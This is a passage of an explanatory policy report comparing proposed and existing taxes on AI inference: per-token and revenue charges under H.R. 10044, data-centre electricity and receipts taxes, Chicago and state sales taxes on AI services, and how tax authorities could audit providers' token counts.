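| Ordinary query | $0.028 | $0.00075 | $0.00056 | $0.00084 | $0.0028 |
| With reasoning | $0.83 | $0.011 | $0.017 | $0.025 | $0.083 |
| Agent task | $73 | $18 | $1.46 | $2.20 | $7.32 |

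H.R. 10044 charges the larger of the amounts in the 2% and 3% columns, so a company that sells everything at list price would owe the same as under Amodei's 3%. Despite its stated purpose, the bill would mostly tax revenue. The token calculation is a fallback for use that brings in little or no money.

That backstop is also hard to apply, because it requires a price for tokens nobody bought. Suppose the service with 100 million users is free. If its tokens have the same mix of input and output as the ordinary query, a year's worth would cost about $680 million at Fable 5.2's prices and $64 million at Gemini 3.8 Flash's. The 2% tax would then be $13.6 million or $1.3 million. A provider whose free model isn't for sale anywhere could argue for the lower comparison, and the Treasury would have to write rules to settle such disputes.

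### Changing the definition of a token

In a New York Times interview reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, Casar said the bill taxes the higher of tokens and revenue to stop companies from "rapidly changing the definition of a token".

*Tax AI to Create Jobs* (Casar, 2026), an op-ed from May, laid out an earlier plan with a different safeguard. It proposed measuring the number of tokens together with the computing power used to train and run the models. The August version replaced the number of tokens with their value, and computing power with revenue. This version is much easier to administer, because companies already have to know their revenue and tax officials don't have to audit FLOP counts.

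The worry about definitions is justified when a tax counts tokens. A provider could switch from billing by the token to billing by "blocks" of four tokens, at four times the price. Customers would pay the same as before, but a tax of 50 cents per million billed units would raise a quarter as much. The provider could also build a tokenizer with longer tokens, but this would take longer because it would normally have to train a model to use them.

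Neither trick works against a tax on value. Four tokens at a cent each are worth the same as one block at four cents, so a 2% tax on either is the same. The bill's first base alone therefore stops the manoeuvre Casar describes.

Taxing revenue helps against other ways of avoiding the tax. Suppose a company charges $1 for each completed task and values the tokens used for it at 10 cents. The tax would be 0.2 cents if based on tokens and 3 cents if based on revenue. As more companies sell finished work instead of tokens, this kind of avoidance will probably matter more than any change of tokenizer.

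*How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel 2026), a brief from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, makes a general case against tokens as a tax base. Each company defines its own tokens and may change the definition later, so Congress would be taxing "a measurement that private companies themselves control". This is a serious objection to plans like Cuban's but a much weaker one to H.R. 10044, because under that bill a company gains nothing by splitting its text into smaller tokens unless the price of the whole text also changes.

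According to Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, the bill defines tokens as discrete units of data. This broad definition makes it hard for a company to avoid the tax by renaming its tokens, but it doesn't fix their size. A picture could count as one unit or, if each patch counts separately as in the earlier example of an image model, as 4,000. At 50 cents per million units, the tax on the picture would be either 0.00005 cents or 0.2 cents.

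A legislature that wanted to tax the number of tokens could name a public tokenizer and require every provider to count text with it, whatever tokenizer its own model used. The tax on the file that Playcode tested would then be the same whether an OpenAI or an Anthropic model processed it. Running a tokenizer costs almost nothing. The method would need a separate scale for images, sound and video, and a tokenizer built mainly for English would make the tax too high on text in other languages.

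Irwin and colleagues would instead set different rates for different model families and languages. They worry less about differences between tokenizers, because the tax would encourage companies to use fewer tokens for the same text. Their concern about language is justified even though their tax is a percentage of the price. If a Swedish prompt takes 35% more tokens than the same prompt in English, at the same price per token, both the price and the tax are 35% higher. Cutting the rate for Swedish from 10% to about 7.4% would make the tax on the two prompts equal. The provider would then have to record the language of each request, which is awkward when a request mixes languages, such as English code with Swedish comments.

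### Who pays

Most of these proposals tax the provider, because providers have the records and there are few of them. According to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced* (2026), H.R. 10044 covers those who develop a foundation model or sell access to one. PRIA also covers those who modify one, and Casar's office says the target is "big AI companies".

A tax that covers both developers and sellers can tax the same tokens twice. Suppose the rate is 3%, and a developer sells access to a cloud company for $100, which the cloud company resells for $120. Without a credit for tax already paid, the developer owes $3 and the cloud company owes $3.60, a total of 5.5% of the final price. A developer that sold directly to the customer for $120 would owe 3%, so the tax would favour companies that train, host and sell their own models. A value-added tax solves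 this by letting each seller deduct the tax already paid on what it bought.

Transactions between related companies create the opposite risk. A developer in a larger group could charge the group's other businesses a dollar a year to use its model and report hardly any revenue. This is presumably why the bill adds related-party transactions to the revenue base. This addition only works if the tax authority can replace the dollar with a realistic price, which again raises the question of fair market value.

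In the op-ed, Casar also called for a higher rate on AI used by large corporations than on AI used by individuals. A provider with direct business accounts could apply two rates fairly easily, but one that sells through a reseller may not know whether the final customer is a large corporation or an individual. PRIA's account of the bill describes rates that vary with unemployment and doesn't mention a separate rate for corporate customers.

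Under Irwin and colleagues' proposal, the developer pays the tax, but the cloud company that runs its model collects the token records, calculates the tax owed and reports it to the government. Involving a second company makes false reporting harder. This safeguard is weaker when one company both develops the model and owns the data centre, as Google does, because that company reports on itself. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same requirements in that case.

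### Exemptions for business, research and small companies

These designs differ most on business use. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. They follow Korinek and Lockwood, who want to avoid discouraging investment in AI. Casar's op-ed takes nearly the opposite approach. It aims the tax at companies that lay people off, and describes slower adoption by big companies as "a feature as much as a bug".

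Irwin and colleagues don't quite reconcile the exemption for business inputs with the rest of their argument. They present the token tax as a kind of robot tax, meant to stop tax systems from favouring automated work over human work. Yet their rule would exempt the tokens a company buys to replace its accounts department with agents, while taxing a student who pays for a chatbot to help with homework. One of their five research recommendations is about catching companies that host their own models to avoid the tax, but a company that uses such a model for its own business would seem to owe nothing anyway.

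A tax on tokens can be meant to raise money from consumers' use of AI or to make replacing workers more expensive. The exemption for business use is consistent with the first aim, but it defeats the second because companies that replace workers with AI would not be taxed for doing so.

The exemption is also hard to apply when a business buys tokens that consumers use. A shop, for example, may buy tokens for a website assistant that answers shoppers' questions for free. If the exemption depends on who buys the tokens, no one pays the tax, but if it depends on who uses them, the provider has to know what the shop does with its tokens.

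Other exemptions are less contentious. H.R. 10044 excludes some research and nonprofit uses. Irwin and colleagues would exempt companies below a revenue threshold, without naming a figure, to protect small firms. With a threshold of $100 million and a 10% rate, a company with $101 million in revenue would owe $10.1 million if the tax applied to all its revenue and $100,000 if it applied only to the part above the threshold. Taxing only the part above the threshold is better, because taxing all revenue gives a growing company a good reason to keep its revenue just below the threshold.

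### Open models and internal use

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without buying tokens. Cuban would exempt open-source models and local inference from the tax. H.R. 10044 would tax some of this use. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, the company deploying an open-weight model would pay if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs.

That condition will be hard to apply. Wamhoff and colleagues raise two problems with a related idea, a tax on companies that replace jobs with AI. A law firm might hire fewer new associates after adopting AI but lay nobody off, and a new company might start out with machines and never have had the workers. The open-weight rule has the same problems. On a plain reading, it would exempt the new company, which has no earlier payroll to reduce, while an older competitor that ran the same model for the same work would pay.

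The tax owed may also be small. Suppose a firm processes 10 trillion tokens a year on its own chips, and other companies sell access to the same model at 30 cents per million tokens (both figures are invented). The firm's tokens are worth $3 million, and the 2% tax is $60,000. A long dispute about whether the firm had meant to cut staff could easily cost more.

Developers' internal use could be worth far more. Suppose a company sells $8 billion of tokens at list price and its own research agents use another $5 billion worth. If the tax covers tokens "processed", the token amount is 2% of $13 billion, or $260 million, which is more than the $240 million on revenue. If the tax covers only tokens that companies "sell", the internal agents add nothing. The choice between the two verbs matters most here, since a growing share of AI work may happen inside the companies that build the models.

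A developer could fairly object that the wider reading taxes the work its research agents do to help make a product, then taxes the product again when customers use it. But exempting internal use would let an AI company automate its own staff's work tax-free while its customers paid tax to do the same.

### Where the taxed use takes place

Irwin and colleagues would collect the tax where the user is billed. If a provider in California runs its model in Iceland for a customer in Greece, the tax goes to Greece. Providers therefore can't reduce the tax by moving data centres to a low-tax country, and countries that use AI without building it still get revenue. Irwin and colleagues regard this as one of the main advantages of a token tax.

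It works well for individuals and less well for large companies. A multinational may have one contract, billed in Ireland, for staff in thirty countries, and Ireland would get all the tax. To split it properly, the provider would have to record where each employee was working. Digital Today reports a related fear about Cuban's plan, that a system for tracking AI usage could expand government surveillance. The customer could instead report each year how its staff are spread across countries, which would be less precise but would reveal much less about individuals.

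The most common objection to an American token tax is that it would help foreign competitors. The strength of that objection also depends on whether the tax is based on the provider's location or the customer's. The AI Daily Brief calls a tax on providers "structurally a subsidy for foreign inference", since American companies could buy from providers abroad. That is true of a tax that falls only on American providers. A tax on sales to American customers would also apply to foreign providers, and would not apply to American providers' exports. If $3 billion of the $8 billion in the earlier example came from customers abroad, the provider would owe 3% of $5 billion, or $150 million instead of $240 million.

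The objection still applies, because the government has to collect from a company that may have no office or assets in the country. Large providers would probably register and pay to keep their business customers, but a small foreign service that sells cheap access to an open model might not.

States face the same choice but have less power to enforce a charge. If California charged companies based in the state, they would have a reason to leave. A charge on use by Californians would apply to providers everywhere, but each provider would have to work out which of its customers were in California.

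Taxing foreign providers can also provoke their governments. Irwin and colleagues note that the United States threatened tariffs against countries that refused to withdraw their digital services taxes, which fell mostly on American companies. They suggest that countries act in regional groups, as the EU did with its data protection law. This might help the EU, but it offers little to a country with no large bloc to join.

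### Whether any jurisdiction has enacted a token tax

No country or American state appears to have enacted a tax on AI tokens by early December 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* describes the token tax as one of many proposals from academics, think tanks and companies. Digital Today judged that federal legislation like Cuban's proposal was not yet likely.

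Many countries already charge value-added tax on AI subscriptions, as they do on other digital services. The tax is a percentage of the price and goes to the country where the customer is, and businesses can usually reclaim it. The token tax designed by Irwin and colleagues has all three features, so in a country with a working value-added tax it would amount to a higher rate on AI services.

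## Choosing between tokens, revenue, electricity and data centres

A government can also charge for inference without counting tokens, by taxing the electricity a data centre uses, the money its operator takes in, or the price customers pay for AI services. Members of Congress have proposed taxes on electricity and on data-centre receipts. Chicago and some states already tax paid AI services under laws they wrote for software.

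### A tax on data-centre electricity

Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon introduced H.R. 10102, the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026*, in August. It would charge data centres 1 cent for every kilowatt-hour they use. The tax would apply to any facility with a capacity or peak load above 1 megawatt that mainly holds equipment for processing, storing or transmitting digital information. It would cover power generated on site as well as power from the grid, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. The money would go in equal parts to funds for conservation, housing, hazardous-waste clean-up, highways and energy loan guarantees.

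The bill doesn't separate training from inference, or AI from other computing. It would tax the servers that hold a bank's records or stream films at the same rate as a cluster training a language model. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) cites a forecast that servers built for AI will use 31% of the world's data-centre electricity this year. If the American share is similar, more than half of the tax would probably fall on other computing, even counting the electricity used to cool the AI servers as part of AI's share.

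Leddy reports that Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year. This estimate is probably too low by now, because it equals 1 cent on each of the 176 billion kilowatt-hours that American data centres used in 2023. Bahi cites a projection of 325 to 580 billion kilowatt-hours by 2028, at which level the tax would raise $3.3 billion to $5.8 billion.

A 100-megawatt data centre running continuously would owe about $8.76 million a year, according to Techstrong IT. The tax applies to all of a facility's electricity once it passes 1 megawatt, so a facility just over that limit would owe about $88,000 a year, while one just under it would owe nothing.

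Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a similar tax in May. It would be scaled so that the largest operators pay the most, according to Particle.news' *Warren Proposes Energy Tax on Data Centers to Fund Worker Protections*. A query would then be taxed more at a large operator than at a small one, even if it used the same electricity. longform.social suggests that the tax might be charged per kilowatt. If that refers to a facility's capacity, the operator would owe the same whether its chips were busy or idle. A charge per kilowatt-hour would instead grow with use.

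Some states could get part of the same effect by ending a tax break. The AI Now Institute's *Tax, Subsidies, and Incentives* notes that many sales-tax exemptions for data centres cover electricity. If a data centre pays 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and the state's sales tax is 6%, ending the exemption would add about half a cent per kilowatt-hour, or half of Salinas's rate. The institute also wants local governments to charge more during energy emergencies such as heatwaves, when extra demand does the most harm.

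### The electricity charge on one query

Google's study *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) found that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. The AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours of that, the processors and memory around them 0.06, idle machines 0.02, and building overheads such as cooling 0.02. Google got 0.10 watt-hours with a narrower method, but H.R. 10102 taxes all the electricity a facility uses, so the higher figure applies. The tax would be $2.40 for a million such prompts.

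Bahi's database has newer figures, drawn from 134 published estimates and adjusted to include server and building overheads but not idle machines. The table applies the 1-cent tax to Google's figure and Bahi's central values.

| Use | Energy (watt-hours) | Tax on a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt, May 2025 | 0.24 | $2.40 |
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | $3.40 |
| One generated image | 1.2 | $12 |
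| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | $47 |
| Prompt of about 100,000 tokens | 40 | $400 |
| Short video clip | 124 | $1,240 |
| Task given to a coding agent | 150 | $1,500 |

The figure for reasoning is uncertain because nine of the ten estimates behind it come from one study that modelled energy use rather than measuring it, and the estimates range from 1.1 to 34 watt-hours.

Direct measurements of the energy used by reasoning also vary widely. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, ran the same models on the same chips with reasoning on and off. Across 44 such pairs, reasoning multiplied the chips' energy use by about 3.7 on average. Fortune (2025) reports a much higher average ratio of 30 from the AI Energy Score project, which tested reasoning models on 1,000 prompts.

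Differences in method probably explain much of that gap. Yang and Armour kept the chips full by serving many requests together, and used test questions that tend to draw long answers even without reasoning. The AI Energy Score runs one query at a time, and some of its comparisons were between different models. A tax collector wouldn't need to settle the question, because the meter records whatever electricity the reasoning used.

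Suppose the eight-chip server running the illustrative model draws 8 kilowatts, including its share of cooling (an invented but plausible figure). It answers 9,500 ordinary queries an hour, so each uses 0.84 watt-hours and the same tax would add $0.0000084, about a ninetieth of what Cuban's 50 cents per million tokens would add. If energy use rises in proportion to the arithmetic, the tax would be $0.00014 on the reasoning query and about 10 cents on the 300-call agent task.

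This probably understates the energy used in reasoning. Yang and Armour found that tokens late in a long output took two to five times as much energy as earlier ones.

An electricity tax rewards energy savings that a token tax does not. Two models in Yang and Armour's tests wrote almost the same number of tokens, but one used 23 times as much energy as the other. Across all their comparisons, the model that wrote more tokens used less energy in 18–24% of pairs. Running a model with 8-bit numbers cut its energy use by about a quarter with little change in its scores, which would reduce the electricity tax owed but not the token tax.

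At 1 cent, though, the tax gives a provider little incentive to use its chips efficiently compared with the reasons it already has. If the chips rent for $2 an hour each, the server costs $16 an hour and the tax adds 8 cents, or 0.5%.

### A tax on data-centre receipts

Senator Ron Wyden's plan, set out in the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), would tax operators of American data centres a "low single-digit" percentage of their gross receipts. It would also end several existing tax breaks for new data centres. The staff published the proposal as a white paper in August and planned to release draft legislative text in the autumn.

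At 3%, the operator of the eight-chip server would owe 48 cents an hour in revenue tax, six times the electricity tax. A customer who rents chips pays for time regardless of what the chips do, so the revenue tax would apply equally to training and inference.

Many data centres have no outside customers, because the company that owns them runs its own models there. The white paper therefore proposes estimating the largest companies' receipts as their costs plus a profit margin, and taxing the estimate if it is higher than actual receipts. Suppose a company's building and chips cost $200 million a year, its electricity, wages and rent cost $60 million, and the margin is 15%. The estimated receipts are $299 million, and a 3% tax on them is about $9 million.

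Under that method, the tax hardly changes with the number of queries. If the company answers twice as many on the same chips, only its electricity cost rises, so the tax per query falls by nearly half. This gives the company some reason to use its chips fully, but it makes the tax a poor measure of inference.

The staff would leave out internet infrastructure, small corporate IT departments and small local operators. All but the largest companies would also get relief for older equipment. If equipment from before 2024 made up 20% of a data centre's assets by cost, the tax would fall by 20%.

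A tax on AI data centres alone would also have to define which data centres count. Senator Mark Warner's bill to remove a tax break from AI data centres covers facilities used at least 20% for AI, but Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson (2026), in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, point out that it doesn't explain how to calculate the 20%. A company could get different figures by measuring floor space, electricity or chip time.

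### Cloud and sales taxes already in force

Chicago applies a lease tax dating from 1974 to the remote use of other people's computers, including cloud software and rented computing infrastructure. The rate rose from 11% to 15% on 1 January 2026 and can't rise again before 2028, according to EY's *Chicago FY26 budget bill increases various taxes* (2026). When the rate was 9%, the Illinois Policy Institute's *Chicago starts taxing ChatGPT, artificial intelligence* reported that the city was applying the tax to paid ChatGPT subscriptions. A Chicago customer with a $20 monthly subscription would now owe $3 a month in tax.

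API use, in which a company's software sends queries directly to a provider's model, is probably taxable too. Under the Chicago Department of Finance's *Nonpossessory Computer Leases* (2015), the tax applies to any use of remote computing or software, including rented processing power. The document predates today's AI services, but paying to have another company's computers process text seems to fit. A Chicago developer that rents chips to train a model seems to owe the tax as well, so this tax base can include some training.

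The guidance exempts free use, customers that lease the same service on to others, and some businesses less than five years old with under $25 million in receipts. It also treats payment for a report that someone writes for the customer as payment for an untaxed service. A company that sells finished reports written by AI might argue that its customers owe nothing, even though a customer who paid for a chatbot and asked it for the same report would owe 15%.

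No state taxed AI as such in January 2026, but 21 taxed software that customers use over the internet, according to *What's New in the World of AI and State Tax?* (Eisenstein and Caissie, 2026). Whether a chatbot counts as such software is unsettled. Many states look for the "true object" of a sale, meaning what the customer is really paying for. Eisenstein and Caissie think that a chatbot's need for enormous computing power, and for staff to supervise that computing power, suggests its customers are buying something other than software.

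The table shows the tax on a $100 AI bill in six places.

| Place | Tax on $100 | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | $15 | Lease of remote computing |
| Texas | Up to $6.60 | Data processing, with 20% of the charge exempt |
| Maryland | $3, if the law covers it | Data or information technology service |
| Connecticut | $1, if the law covers it | Computer and data processing |
| Illinois outside Chicago | None | Untaxed online software |
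| Indiana | None | Untaxed service |

Texas is the clearest case of a state taxing inference. *AI as a Service* (Prywes and Laughlin, 2026) explains that the state treats predictions and recommendations supplied through an API as data processing. The combined state and local rate is usually 8.25%, but it applies to only 80% of the charge. Texas classifies the service by what the seller does, regardless of the buyer's purpose, and a taxpayers' association says this approach goes beyond the statute. Morgan Lewis' *Indiana Rules AI Chatbot Access Not Subject to Sales and Use Tax* (2025) describes the opposite result in Indiana, and the Sales Tax Institute's *Illinois Says Artificial Intelligence Services Are Not Subject to Sales Tax* describes a result similar to Indiana's.

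More states are extending their taxes to online services. The Sales Tax Institute's *States Expand Sales Tax into New Frontiers* lists Maryland's 3% tax and new laws in Washington and Utah. Selling tokens in advance doesn't avoid these taxes. In *AI Tokens and Sales Tax*, Kranz, Nebergall and Hague (2026) advise sellers to base the tax treatment of a token on the service it buys. This can be hard to do when a customer may spend the same tokens on services that a state taxes differently.

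These taxes mostly apply to inference, because that is what AI customers buy. They don't cover training or research agents that a developer runs on its own chips. They also tax reasoning inconsistently. An API customer pays more tax when the model reasons for longer, because the bill rises, while a subscriber on a fixed monthly fee pays the same tax however much the model reasons.

Since January, Chicago has also charged social media companies 50 cents a month for each Chicago consumer above the first 100,000. A similar per-user tax on chatbots would be easy to calculate from account records, but it would have the same defect as a tax on fixed subscriptions.

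### Taxing consumers or taxing production

Economists object more to taxing AI in the middle of a supply chain than to taxing AI itself. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, favour taxes on AI services that people buy for their own use. They oppose taxes on robots and computing power for now, comparing a compute tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". Under that distinction, taxing a consumer's chatbot is sound, taxing a data centre is harmful, and a token tax is acceptable only if it exempts sales between businesses.

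Their main concern is that a tax on business purchases builds up, as in the earlier case where a developer and a reseller both owed tax on the same tokens. A longer supply chain makes the effect larger. In the example below, four companies each add some value, a 3% tax applies to every sale, and each company passes the tax on in its price.

| Sale | Value added | Tax on this sale | Price including tax |
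|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre sells chip time | $40 | $1.20 | $41.20 |
| Model developer sells tokens | $20 | $1.84 | $63.04 |
| Software company sells a bookkeeping tool | $20 | $2.49 | $85.53 |
| Accountant bills a client | $20 | $3.17 | $108.69 |

The client pays almost 8.7% in tax, although the rate is 3%, because four sales are taxed. If one company owned the data centre, the model and the bookkeeping tool, there would be only two taxable sales and the client would pay about 5.5%. A tax of 8.7% on the final sale alone would raise the same amount however many companies were involved.

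No proposal taxes all four sales, but separate taxes could together have much the same effect. Wyden's tax would apply to the data centre and H.R. 10044 to the developer, and Texas or Chicago might tax the bookkeeping tool. The electricity tax applies only once, but it adds to the cost of everything that uses the data centre.

Exempting business purchases of AI tokens makes more sense in a country with a broad value-added tax, where the government eventually taxes what the business sells, such as an accountant's services. The United States has no such federal tax, and Eisenstein and Caissie note that states generally don't tax accountants' or lawyers' services. If an accountant bought AI tokens tax-free, the client's bill would probably carry no sales tax either. Korinek and Lockwood recommend a general shift towards consumption taxes, which would close that gap, but an AI tax with a business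 exemption wouldn't close it alone.

If AI systems one day run companies by themselves and reinvest most of what they earn, there may be little human consumption to tax. Korinek and Lockwood think governments might then need to tax the resources those systems accumulate.

### Who bears the cost

A tax on receipts can take a large share of a company's profit. *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Percent* (Adam Michel, 2026) gives the example of a data centre with $220 million in revenue and a 15% profit margin. A 3% tax is $6.6 million, or 20% of the $33 million profit. In Santa Clara County, California, existing taxes would already take 80% of profit, so this tax would take the rest. Michel, of the libertarian Cato Institute, adds that the tax is heaviest for companies with low margins and that the most profitable large companies can bear it more easily. Lautz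 and colleagues, at the Tax Foundation, make the same point with a 4% tax, which takes 40% of profit at a 10% margin and 200% at a 2% margin.

These figures assume that the operator can't raise its prices. If it can raise them by about 3%, its customers pay the tax and its profit hardly changes. While demand for computing exceeds supply, operators can probably pass on much of the tax. A small operator with long fixed-price contracts might not be able to, so it would be the most likely to end up in the position Michel describes.

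The cost of a tax to ordinary users depends heavily on what is taxed. Someone who gets 20 short chat answers a day would add about 2.5 cents a year to a provider's electricity tax. The same person would pay $36 a year in Chicago tax on a $20 monthly subscription, as would a subscriber who runs agents all day. Chicago's tax doesn't apply to free users, but an electricity tax covers their queries, and the provider has to recover that cost from advertisers or paying customers.

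The 1-megawatt limit in an electricity tax applies to the building rather than the business, so even a two-person company that rents a few chips in a large data centre pays the tax through its rent. Chicago's exemption for new businesses targets small businesses better because it depends on the receipts of the buyer or seller.

### Use moving abroad

Taxes on American data centres give companies a reason to build elsewhere. The Tax Foundation raises this objection to both Wyden's and Warner's plans, neither of which covers data centres abroad. The white paper leaves open whether to tax data centres abroad, although it proposes taxing services that data centres in space provide to American customers.

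When operators decide where to put their chips, an extra 0.5% on the cost of chip time is unlikely to outweigh the price of power, the speed of construction or the risk of putting valuable chips in another country. Wyden's 3% is a stronger reason to move computing abroad, especially training, which doesn't need to be near customers. Warren's tax could give the largest operators an even stronger reason, depending on its top rate.

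Chicago's tax avoids most of this problem because it applies to use in the city even if the computer is elsewhere. When a company has staff in several places, the city presumes that each person's use takes place at their main office, which is a workable way to handle multinational contracts. If a seller has no presence in the city, the customer has to report the tax.

### Raising money or discouraging use

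A tax that sharply reduces AI use leaves less of it to tax. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel argue that most AI tax proposals have this conflict built in.

An electricity tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour would barely change the cost of computing, so it would raise a predictable sum and discourage almost no use. A tax of 40 cents would add 20% to the cost of the eight-chip server. Applied to 2023 electricity use, it would raise $70 billion if nobody used less, but only $35 billion if use fell by half. It would also heavily tax every bank and hospital that keeps records in a large data centre.

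If a tax is meant to address a harm from AI, reducing AI use can be a benefit. ITEP, the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, lists addressing AI's specific harms as one way Congress could use its taxing power. If the harm is strain on the electricity grid, a tax on electricity addresses it directly, though the strain is the same whatever the computers are doing. If the harm is job losses, electricity use is a poor measure of it, because a video generator may use far more power than a system that replaces a clerk. Even Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, accepts that a compute tax may be sensible for someone who simply wants less AI.

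Falling token prices affect the tax bases differently. Suppose that in one year the price of a token and the electricity needed to produce it both halve, while the number of tokens triples. A flat charge per token then raises three times as much as before, while a tax on revenue or electricity raises one and a half times as much. If competition lowers prices faster than energy use per token falls, receipts from the revenue tax grow more slowly than receipts from the electricity tax.

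Gordon and Patel think none of these taxes would raise enough to change the government's finances. They cite research in which AI lowers projected federal debt in every scenario, but debt still rises well above its present level. They would rather tax capital income more heavily, because investors are likely to get much of the gain from AI. In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* (2026), Michel says even a 100% tax on next year's AI spending wouldn't cover the federal deficit. This is a fair objection to replacing taxes on wages with an AI tax, but it has little force against Salinas's bill, which only has to pay for five modest programmes.

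### The supporters' case

Supporters of charges on AI services argue that the government loses tax revenue when a company replaces workers with software. Korinek and Lockwood report that about three-quarters of federal revenue comes from labour. Ramzanali adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they aren't profitable. Five large technology companies that supply or distribute AI received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025.

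Suppose a company replaces an employee who earned $60,000 with AI services costing $20,000. The government loses the worker's income tax and $9,180 in payroll taxes, counting both the employer's and the worker's halves. A 3% tax on the AI revenue would recover $600, and an electricity tax would recover much less.

Opponents reply that the $40,000 saved can still be taxed. If it becomes profit, the 21% corporate tax takes $8,400, and shareholders may owe more later. If the company cuts its prices instead, customers gain and the government gets much less. The size of the revenue loss therefore depends mainly on whether the company that adopts AI pays tax on its profits.

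Economists also disagree about how lightly the tax system treats machines. Michel reports an estimate by Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo that labour is taxed at an effective rate of about 25%, and equipment and software at about 5%. Michel believes the lower figure mostly reflects the timing of deductions, and cites other work that puts average tax rates on investment between the mid-20s and mid-30s. If the gap is as large as the first estimate suggests, changing the rules for deductions would address it more directly than taxing tokens or electricity. Leddy reports that ITEP recommends such changes.

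The supporters' better argument may be that the tax base grows with AI. If wages shrink as a share of the economy while spending on AI rises, a small tax on that spending will bring in more each year without Congress acting. A tax on profits might eventually do the same, but AI companies can grow for years before they make a profit.

### Comparing the tax bases

| Base | Revenue | Incentive to save compute | Treatment of reasoning | Covers training | Collection |
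|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | Grows with use, but depends on which tokens count | Rewards shorter text, not smaller models | Taxed if hidden tokens count | Only if the law includes it | Needs a definition and token records |
| AI revenue | Grows with spending | Slight | Taxed when customers pay more for it | Not directly | Uses ordinary accounts |
| Data-centre electricity | About $1.8 billion at 1 cent and 2023 use | Rewards every saving, but weakly at 1 cent | Taxed by the energy it uses | Yes | Uses meters; can't isolate AI without more of them |
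| Data-centre receipts | Depends on the rate and exemptions | Slight; may reward fuller use of chips | Taxed by chip time, if at all | Yes | Hard for companies that serve themselves |
| Sales of AI services | Leaves out free and internal use | Slight | Taxed by API, usually not by subscription | Only some rented computing | Simple where software is already taxable |

A government that mainly wants to raise money should charge a percentage of what customers pay for AI. It can do this through existing sales-tax or value-added-tax systems, without defining a token. The difficult choice is whether to include business customers, because exempting them in the United States would leave untaxed much of the AI use that worries the tax's supporters.

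A government concerned about the grid should tax electricity, preferably at a rate that rises when power is scarce. It does not need to know whether the computers are running AI. Neither tax is likely to slow automation much at the rates now proposed. An employer that can replace $60,000 of wages with $20,000 of AI services will still do so if a tax raises the cost of those services to $20,600.

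## Checking the count

The company that owes a charge on inference usually holds the best evidence of how much it owes. Its usage records list the tokens in every call, and outsiders see few of these records. A regulator or tax authority can compare them with evidence from other parties, but each party measures something slightly different.

| Who could check | Records | What they can establish | What they leave out |
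|---|---|---|---|
| The provider itself | Usage record for each call | Tokens by type and model | Any use it didn't log |
| The cloud company | Chip-hours, customer accounts, broad type of work | How long the chips ran, and for whom | Token counts and model size |
| The electricity supplier | Meter readings | Roughly how busy the building was | What the chips were doing |
| The customer | Invoices and visible answers | Tokens in the text it can see | Hidden reasoning |
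| An outside auditor | Whatever a law or contract opens to it | A recount of sampled requests | Requests missing from the records |

Irwin and colleagues point out that a provider could overcharge customers by overstating its token count while reporting too few tokens to the tax authority. The easiest check is to compare a sample of customers' invoices with the provider's tax return, but this can't cover free or internal use, which isn't invoiced.

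### When tokens and chip-hours disagree

Suppose a provider rents 800 H100 chips for a 30-day month to serve the illustrative model, and reports 600 billion billed tokens, excluding cached ones. At two operations per active parameter, those tokens required 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The cloud company records 576,000 chip-hours. At the 10% utilisation assumed earlier, the chips performed about 2.05 × 10^23 FLOP, so the billed tokens account for only 59% of that computation.

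An auditor would first ask what else the chips were used for. In this example, the provider gives the auditor logs for a free chat service and for its own testing.

| Item | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours at 10% utilisation | 1,025 billion | 2.05 × 10^23 |
| Billed tokens | 600 billion | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| Free chat service | 150 billion | 3.0 × 10^22 |
| The provider's own testing | 50 billion | 1.0 × 10^22 |
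| Unexplained | 225 billion | 4.5 × 10^22 |

At 50 cents per million tokens, the tax on the unexplained part would be $112,500, but the provider may owe none of it. If the chips ran at 8% utilisation, they performed 1.64 × 10^23 FLOP, and the gap falls to about 2%, which attention and rejected draft tokens could explain. Checking chip-hours can therefore reveal that a provider has reported only half its use, but not that it has left out a tenth, without a good measurement of utilisation.

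The auditor could narrow the range by running the same model on a similar server and counting the tokens it processes in an hour. An electricity meter also helps a little, because idle chips draw less power than busy ones. If the gap remains, the auditor needs the provider's job records, since the missing work could be serving unreported customers, fine-tuning, or running a larger model than declared.

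### The three-stage audit

Irwin and colleagues propose an audit for a token tax in which the cloud company is the main record-keeper. Drawing on earlier work by Heim and others, they note that large cloud companies already record how much computing each customer uses and whether it is for training or inference. They want governments to require token records as well.

In the first stage, the cloud company checks the token count without access to the model's internals, and the tax authority compares the result with what the developer reported. If that fails, the authority moves to the second stage, a norm rate, which Irwin and colleagues adapt from Norway's approach to tax evasion. An independent commission would keep an up-to-date average of the tokens each type of model uses per request, and a developer that reported an implausibly low number would be taxed on the average instead. In the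 third stage, the developer must show outside auditors how the model generated its output. Irwin and colleagues treat this as a last resort because developers want to protect their intellectual property.

They also concede that the first two stages are unsolved research problems. A government that introduced the tax now would have to start with the last resort.

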